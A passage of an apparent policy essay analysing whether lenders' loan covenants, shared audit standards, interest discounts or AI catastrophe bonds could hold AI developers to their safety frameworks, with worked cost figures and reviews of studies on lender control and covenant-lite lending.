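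Lenders could attach the framework in force at signing to the contract and require their consent to any weaker version. That would stop revisions without the lenders' knowledge, but a five-year loan might then tie a developer to tests that became useless within a year. The contract could instead allow changes that an outside expert judged at least as protective. That seems better to me than keeping the original version, though the expert would still have to decide whether, say, stronger security makes up for fewer evaluations.

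Judging by the scores in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, promises about risk governance, meaning who is responsible and who checks their work, would probably be easier to put in a contract than promises about risk analysis and evaluation. The median developer scored 20% on governance, but combining the best practices found across developers would give 75%. On risk analysis and evaluation, the median was 17% and the best combination only 39%. One explanation the study offers is that governance can draw on precedents from other industries, while methods for analyzing the risks of advanced AI may still be in development.

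An auditor could confirm fairly easily that a developer has a safety officer, reports to its board and ran the listed tests before a release. Confirming that the tests were good enough would be much harder. Only seven of the twelve policies in METR's comparison included a commitment to draw out a model's full capabilities during evaluations. A developer that doesn't do this could complete every test on the list and still underestimate what its model can do.

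The most enforceable safety covenants would therefore be narrow promises about facts, such as a named evaluation finished by a certain date or a report delivered on time. A developer that skipped its tests would breach them, but one that ran them badly probably would not.

### What lenders have controlled before

Lenders sometimes write covenants about how a company is managed. In *Debt Contracting on Management*, Akins, De Angelis and Gaulin (2020) studied loan terms that restrict changes of management, which lenders use when losing the chief executive would put repayment at risk. Under these terms, the likelihood that the chief executive would change fell by more than half. Such a covenant is easy to check because everyone can see whether the chief executive has left.

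The legal advice on AI goes further into a company's operations. Goulston & Storrs suggests covenants that require borrowers to maintain "reasonable AI governance frameworks", internal controls and risk management policies, partly to give lenders early warning. This is the published proposal closest to the maintenance test, but it leaves "reasonable" undefined and does not call for a yearly audit. The firm also doubts that AI-specific terms will soon become a uniform market standard. Bloomberg Law's earlier *How AI Training Data Disputes May Shape Lending Risks* (2025) focused on lawsuits over training data and recommended covenants on the borrower's intellectual property rights.

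Some evidence suggests that lenders can make companies operate more cautiously. In *Operating Risk and the Scope of Lender Control Rights*, Karolyi and Sedunov (2017) compared companies that had just breached a financial covenant with others that had just avoided one. They built measures of operating risk for eleven industries, including airlines, mining, oil and gas, and semiconductors. Companies took less operating risk after a breach, and their chance of distress within a year fell by as much as 10%.

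CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Operating Risk and the Rights of Lenders to Control It*, another summary of the research, points out that a breach also makes credit more expensive, which can tempt managers to take bigger risks. The measured fall is net of any such increase in risk, so the true effect may be larger.

Karolyi and Sedunov found the effect mainly among companies that had no credit rating or whose accounts were harder to trust. Lenders also had more influence when they could coordinate easily, had experience of active management and expected to lose a lot in a default. A young AI developer that shares little information fits part of this description. But few banks have experience of managing AI risks.

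The covenants in this research were financial. Lenders gained influence when a borrower breached one, and they used that influence to reduce risks in the business. An ordinary cash or revenue test might therefore give a developer's lenders some say over safety, but only if the developer ran into financial trouble. A developer could cut back on evaluations while growing quickly and passing every financial test.

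The research also concerns risks to the borrower's own survival, whereas much of the harm from an AI accident could fall on other people. Suppose lenders are owed $500 million, and each year there is a one-in-1,000 chance of an accident that would bankrupt the developer and do $100 billion of damage to others. The expected cost is $100 million a year for everyone else but at most $500,000 for the lenders. Concern for repayment alone would give the lenders no reason to insist on a precaution that cost them more than $500,000 a year.

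Guarantees reduce the lenders' stake further. In the chip financing for Anthropic, the investors with the most reason to care about its safety practices hold the junior debt that Broadcom does not back, about 13% of the total.

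## Would safety covenants survive competition among AI's lenders?

Safety covenants would probably last only if they burdened developers very little, or if the law gave every lender the same reason to ask for them. Quarterly financial tests protected lenders' own money, and most lenders to large, heavily indebted companies still gave them up. A safety covenant would mainly protect other people, so lenders would have less reason to hold out for one when a borrower objected.

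### What a rival lender can offer

Suppose a developer wants to borrow $5 billion, and one lender asks for a safety covenant. The developer would pay up to 20 basis points (0.2 percentage points) a year, or $10 million, to avoid it. That figure reflects the cost of audits, staff time, possible delays and the risk that lenders will use a breach to demand better terms.

With the covenant, the lender needs a spread of 4 percentage points, or $200 million a year, to make the loan worthwhile. A rival that leaves the covenant out can charge anything below $210 million and win the deal. At $205 million, the rival earns $5 million more than the first lender would have, and the developer is $5 million better off.

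A careful rival would also count the value it gives up by leaving the covenant out, which is the reduction in its expected losses minus the cost of monitoring. The table shows how the developer would compare the offers.

| Offer | What the lender needs to charge | Cost of the covenant to the developer | Developer's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the covenant | $200 million | $10 million | $210 million |
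| Without it, from a rival that thinks the covenant is worth $5 million | $205 million | None | $205 million |
| Without it, from a rival that thinks the covenant is worth $15 million | $215 million | None | $215 million |
| Without it, from a rival that ignores safety risk | $200 million | None | $200 million |

The covenant stays only if it saves lenders more than $10 million a year after monitoring costs and rival lenders know this. A rival that ignores the risk wins the deal even if the covenant is worth $15 million, because to keep the developer, the first lender would have to charge less than $190 million, at least $10 million below what it needs.

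A lender with no rivals would face a similar choice, because the developer would offer it up to $10 million a year more to drop the covenant. A lender interested only in profit would accept unless the covenant saved it more than that. Competition makes lenders more likely to drop the covenant mainly when some of them misjudge the risk.

A $10 million saving is a lot to expect from a safety covenant. The saving equals the reduction in the yearly chance of a safety failure multiplied by lenders' losses from such a failure.

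| What lenders would lose in a failure | Fall in the yearly chance needed to save $10 million |
|---|---|
| The whole $5 billion | 0.2 percentage points |
| Half of it | 0.4 points |
| Half of the 13% that no guarantor covers ($325 million) | 3.1 points |

The last row assumes a guarantor covers as much of the loan as Broadcom does in the chip financing for Anthropic. If the yearly chance of failure were one in 1,000, a covenant that eliminated the danger would save lenders at most $5 million.

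These figures leave out one benefit to lenders. A covenant might warn them in time to stop lending, which would reduce their losses even if the failure happened.

A covenant's cost to the developer depends heavily on its design. Twenty basis points could easily cover a duty to report incidents, but a covenant that delays a new model could cost far more. A developer with revenue of $47 billion a year takes in about $129 million a day. If a new model would raise revenue by a tenth, each day of delay costs about $13 million in revenue, more than the covenant's cost for a year in this example.

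### The pressures that removed quarterly tests

By late 2026, money for data center builders with weak credit had become scarcer, so competition among lenders was less of a threat to covenants in their loans. But these builders don't train models. The leading developers do, so they are the ones that could keep a safety promise, and they have the most alternatives to a bank loan. They can sell shares, lease chips that another company has financed, or borrow from a supplier, as Anthropic does from Broadcom. A bank that insisted on a safety covenant could lose a developer's credit line and perhaps the fees from its next share sale. Competition to lend to these developers would put at least as much pressure on safety covenants as it did on quarterly tests.

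Lenders' desire for loans that are easy to resell would be a greater obstacle to safety covenants. Hwang, Nili and McClane (2024), in *The Lost Promise of Private Ordering*, explain that non-bank investors are content with simple contracts because uniform loans are easier to trade. Every loan fund can interpret a leverage ratio, but few could judge how a failed safety evaluation affects a loan's value. A yearly certificate showing only whether the developer passed would be simpler, but it would give lenders little information.

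Scattered ownership is less of a problem for now. Ten banks made CoreWeave's July 2025 loan, and a group that small could hire one expert and agree on a waiver. But AI-related borrowers also sold about $55 billion of high-yield bonds in 2026, according to 董's *银行撤退、债券折价，AI建设潮的钱不好借了*, an article on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn that draws on reporting by The Information. Bondholders are much harder to bring together. If borrowers later refinance bank loans with bonds, safety covenants could disappear in the process, as quarterly tests did.

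Reputation would be a poorer substitute for a safety covenant than for a financial one. Lenders can see when a sponsor has taken money out of a failing company, but they may never find out that a developer has skipped its evaluations, because a skipped evaluation usually doesn't lead to an accident. They may still accept the developer's reputation in place of a covenant, particularly if the developer already publishes a safety framework.

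Weak incentives to enforce would probably undermine safety covenants the most. Lenders often waive breaches of financial covenants even when their own money is at risk. A developer that breaches a safety covenant may still be growing fast and paying on time, and calling a default could ruin a good loan. Lenders would be tempted to waive the breach for a fee, and a developer that expected this would treat the covenant as a small expense.

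Lenders may also fail to notice a breach. Campbell's *How JPMorgan, Citi Missed Megaspeed Risks in a $2.8 Billion Data Center* describes a 2025 loan to a data center operator that did business with Megaspeed, a company now under investigation over alleged chip smuggling. Spotting that risk required a legal check on a particular customer, of the kind large banks make all the time. Judging whether a developer has tested its model properly is much harder.

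### The pessimistic case from two legal studies

Hwang and colleagues collected 7,638 corporate loan agreements from 2011 to 2021 and interviewed lawyers who negotiate them. They argue that covenants can restrain managers for the benefit of both lenders and shareholders, but that lenders have been giving up covenants on how companies are run as well as on their finances. They call the result "gov-lite" lending and blame competition among lenders and the resale of loans.

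Environmental covenants are the nearest precedent for a safety covenant. They usually require the borrower to obey environmental law and tell lenders about problems. Many also require the borrower to audit its own policies or check on companies it does business with.

The share of new loans with an environmental covenant fell from 73% in 2012 to just under 57% in 2021, mostly after 2017. The remaining covenants also weakened. The share of borrowers that had to monitor other companies fell from 34% in 2013 to 13% in 2021. The share whose covenant covered only material problems rose from 81% to 91%, and Hwang and colleagues think this limit makes covenants hard to enforce. The decline in third-party monitoring is a bad sign for safety covenants in data center loans, where the borrower would have to monitor the developer using its building.

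The twenty largest lenders, all regulated banks, included environmental covenants in their loans at a fairly steady rate. The decline came from the others, mostly unregulated lenders and smaller banks. Hwang and colleagues see this as a sign that competition among smaller lenders drove the change. That is plausible, but the percentages don't account for who was borrowing. If smaller lenders were making more loans to software companies and fewer to refineries, their use of environmental covenants would have fallen anyway.

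More than half of new loans still had an environmental covenant in 2021, so these covenants have survived better than quarterly tests did in the leveraged loan market. The law probably helped, because pollution can bring fines and cleanup costs that leave a borrower less able to repay, and a bank that seizes contaminated land may have to pay for the cleanup. Lenders have less to fear from AI law, so they would have less reason to insist on a safety covenant.

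In a study of enforcement, *Reconsidering Creditor Governance in a Time of Financial Alchemy*, McClane (2020) argues that lenders' influence over a company depends on their incentives and bargaining power, because that influence comes from a contract. Both can weaken when banks sell loans to CLOs. A bank that has sold most of a loan has less to lose, and strong demand from CLOs makes it easier for the borrower to find another lender.

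McClane examined the covenant violations that public companies reported from 2008 to 2018. After a violation, companies whose loans were not in CLOs generally became more cautious with money, and their performance improved. Companies whose loans were in CLOs changed less, and on some measures not at all, and their chief executives or presidents were 32% less likely to leave suddenly.

McClane says this does not prove that CLOs caused the difference. The gap was not statistically significant for total assets, cash flow, new debt or cash spent on acquisitions. In Bird and colleagues' older data, by contrast, lenders enforced covenants slightly more often when a loan had an institutional investor. McClane's result is still discouraging for safety covenants, because the lenders in that study had their own money at stake.

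Both studies leave open the possibility that lenders can govern companies by contract. McClane thinks intervention usually helps and wants regulation to restore it. Hwang and colleagues suggest that people living near a polluter could press its bank to demand an environmental covenant, and they saw direct lending as an area where covenants were still strong. The lawyers they interviewed in late 2021 and early 2022 said direct lenders insisted on access to managers and often on a nonvoting observer at board meetings. But covenant-lite terms have since spread in private credit too, which makes direct lending a less reassuring exception.

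### The case that safety covenants would last

Very few banks can arrange the largest AI loans. According to 董, MUFG and JPMorgan jointly led $38 billion of financing for two Oracle projects, and Sumitomo Mitsui helped lead the $18 billion loan for Oracle's New Mexico site. If all the banks able to lead such deals wanted a safety covenant, a borrower would struggle to raise that much without one.

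Those banks could also lose heavily from a failure far short of a catastrophe. Chips and data centers are worth little to a lender if no customers pay to use them. Suppose a developer has a 2% chance each year of having to withdraw its main model for months after a serious incident, and the withdrawal would cost its lenders a fifth of their $5 billion. Their expected loss is $20 million a year. A covenant that halved the chance would save them $10 million, the same amount it costs the developer in the earlier example.

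Large lenders have another reason to want safety covenants, because an accident at one AI developer could lower the value of their loans to others. Suppose a bank has lent $500 million to the developer responsible and $30 billion to other AI borrowers. If the accident lowers the value of those other loans by 5%, the bank loses $1.5 billion, three times what it lent to the developer. A small fund with a single AI loan would not take such losses into account. This could lead the biggest banks to defend safety covenants, much as the biggest lenders kept their environmental covenants.

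Lenders also gained bargaining power in late 2026. All four high-yield data center bonds sold between July and the time of 董's article sold below face value, compared with three of the previous ten. CleanSpark sold its bonds at 98.5 cents on the dollar, at 7.875% interest, and agreed to repay the principal in installments. One fund manager said many companies were racing to open as much capacity as possible and treated the cost of borrowing as secondary. A borrower in that position might readily accept a covenant that costs money but doesn't delay its projects.

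Finally, blockers show that lenders can make a new clause standard within a few years, even in a market where borrowers usually get the terms they want.

These are good reasons to think some safety covenants could last, but the lenders' advantages are poorly suited to securing them. The largest loans mostly go to companies that own buildings and chips, and CleanSpark's investors used their power to get a better price and earlier repayment. That power may not last. Reuters noted in November that some of the banks now holding back had been lining up to fund AI deals only weeks earlier. On December 1, *Data-centre debt faces a reckoning over leverage and refinancing* (Asthana, 2026) still described competition to finance digital infrastructure as a test of lender protections.

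Uptier blockers spread because lenders had just lost money and the clause put almost no burden on healthy borrowers. A duty to report safety incidents would be a similarly light burden, so it might spread after a visible accident. Requiring an evaluation before a developer can borrow for a larger model is more like limiting unrestricted subsidiaries. Lenders mostly failed to get those limits because they interfere with ordinary business. No lender appears to have lost money yet because of a safety failure at an AI developer.

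### A rule that reaches every lender

Events in Asia in late 2026 showed how quickly a public rule can change loan terms. In mid-November, bankers at Asian and European lenders said they had not copied the export clause from the Bridge Data Centres loan. Dina traces that clause to decisions at JPMorgan's and Citigroup's head offices in New York. On November 19, the United States began requiring a license to export certain advanced chips.

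By early December, lenders were increasingly requiring borrowers to prove they held the licenses before drawing money to buy chips, according to The News International's *US chip curbs trigger bank scrutiny of Asia AI data centres* (2026). AsiaOne's *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny of Asia AI data* (2026) reports that banks were also delaying plans to sell loans to other lenders. El Financiero's *¿Se ‘enfría’ el negocio de la IA?* (2026) describes banks holding back large data center deals because the rules might hurt their customers.

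The licensing requirement made it riskier for lenders to win business by ignoring the rule, because a borrower without a license might get no chips and therefore have no income to repay its loan.

A safety law could work in the same way. If a developer needed to pass an outside audit before releasing a model, a failed audit would cut off revenue, and lenders would want to see the result before they lent. But their covenants would probably go no further than the law, so they would have the same gaps, and lenders would have little reason to keep them if the government repealed the law.

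Regulators could instead tell lenders what to put in their contracts. McClane proposes minimum loan terms for all lending institutions, including nonbanks, so that a borrower could not avoid them by changing lenders. The proposal concerns financial monitoring, but regulators could take the same approach to safety covenants. McClane concedes that such rules could make lending less efficient, that different borrowers need different tests, and that companies can manipulate definitions. McClane also suggests making the arranger keep part of the loan until it is repaid. That would give the arranger more reason to monitor the borrower, but no more bargaining power.

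A rule for lenders would also have to apply very widely. Some borrowers avoided the 2013 guidance on leveraged lending by switching from banks to unregulated lenders. Hwang and colleagues argue that this gave those lenders a lasting foothold, though Abuzov and colleagues estimate that banks lost little market share. AI developers have more ways to avoid a rule than those borrowers had. It would have to cover suppliers such as Broadcom as well as foreign lenders, and even then a developer could raise money by selling shares.

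### A shared standard or a common clause

Lenders would find a safety covenant easier to use if it referred to an outside audit standard. The contract could require the borrower to pass an audit each year, so lenders would not have to judge the evaluations themselves. Every loan could use the same test, which would also make loans easier to resell. The standard planned under the White House accord of September 2026 could serve this purpose once it exists.

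A standard that every leading developer will accept may be easy to pass, and developers would normally choose and pay their own auditors. Borrowers may also resist even simple outside checks. Hwang and colleagues found that, among loans that still restricted deals with company insiders, the share requiring an independent party to certify that the terms were fair fell from 7% to 2%.

A trade association could publish a model safety covenant, as the American loan market's trade association did with wording against uptiers. Lenders would then avoid the cost of drafting their own, and asking for one would seem less distrustful. But no one would have to use it, and a sought-after developer could ask lenders to remove it or limit it to "material" failures. If lenders agreed with each other to refuse any loan without the clause, they could face antitrust complaints.

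Lenders might have more success offering a discount for good safety practices. Hwang and colleagues found that while ordinary environmental covenants were declining, a newer type that lowers the interest rate if the borrower meets environmental targets was growing rapidly. In their data, 26 borrowers had agreed to one before 2021, and another 72 did so that year. In 2020, for example, Barings offered a loan whose spread depended on five environmental, social and governance targets, checked once a year.

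Borrowers have little reason to oppose a clause that can only save them money, but a small discount is a weak incentive. A discount of 5 basis points on $5 billion is worth $2.5 million a year, a quarter of what the safety covenant costs the developer in the earlier example. The developer would take the discount only if it already met most of the targets, so the lender would be paying for practices the developer would have followed anyway.

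### Catastrophe bonds

Insurance could put a price on safety without relying on lenders. Ordinary insurers have trouble covering extreme AI accidents because they have no past losses to base a price on, and one accident could cost more than any single insurer can pay. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, which already cover hurricanes and earthquakes.

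A developer would set up a separate company to sell the bonds and hold the investors' money in safe assets. The developer would pay the investors a yearly premium. If a defined AI catastrophe occurred, the investors would lose some or all of their principal, which would go toward the damage. The premium would include a surcharge based on an independent index of the developer's safety practices, so careless developers would pay more.

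This solves a problem that a loan covenant can't, which is that a developer's lenders bear little of the harm an accident does to other people. These investors would agree to bear some of it in return for a high yield. The surcharge would also change with the index, so nobody would have to decide whether to call a default. Loans already require borrowers to keep up their insurance, and they could also require a developer to keep a minimum amount of this cover, which lenders could easily check.

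The proposal's main weakness is how little cover it would provide. It assumes that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money in an average year and would want an extra return of four to six times that, so the premium would be 10–14% of the cover. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the cost of the safety covenant in the earlier example, they could support $350–500 million of cover in total, or $70–100 million each. Each developer's cover would pay for at most 0.1% of a $100 billion accident. The proposal suggests that the whole market could grow to $3–5 billion within years, which would still cover no more than 5% of such an accident.

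The surcharge would also be small at first. If poor safety practices added 4 percentage points to the premium rate on $100 million of cover, the developer would pay an extra $4 million a year. On $1 billion of cover it would pay an extra $40 million, still under 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $47 billion.

Investors and developers would also have to agree on what counts as a catastrophe. Paying only after a court awards damages would be accurate but slow. A measurable trigger, such as an AI system gaining unauthorized access to a set amount of resources, would allow faster payment but might not cover the accident that actually happens. A trigger based on industry-wide losses would avoid arguments over blame but make each developer share the cost of the others' mistakes. AI Frontiers suggests a combination in which money is set aside after a technical failure and paid out once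 a court confirms liability.

AI catastrophe bonds may also be harder to sell than hurricane bonds. A hurricane has little effect on the stock market, but an AI disaster would probably send AI shares down just as the bondholders lost their money. According to the proposal, a lack of buyers would suggest that the risk is higher than developers or regulators assume. It could equally mean that investors don't know how to estimate the risk.

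Finally, investors could price the bonds only if developers published data on their risks and accepted outside audits, and a developer that refused these terms in a loan might refuse them here too. Under the proposal, regulators could respond by requiring a minimum amount of cover as a condition of a license.
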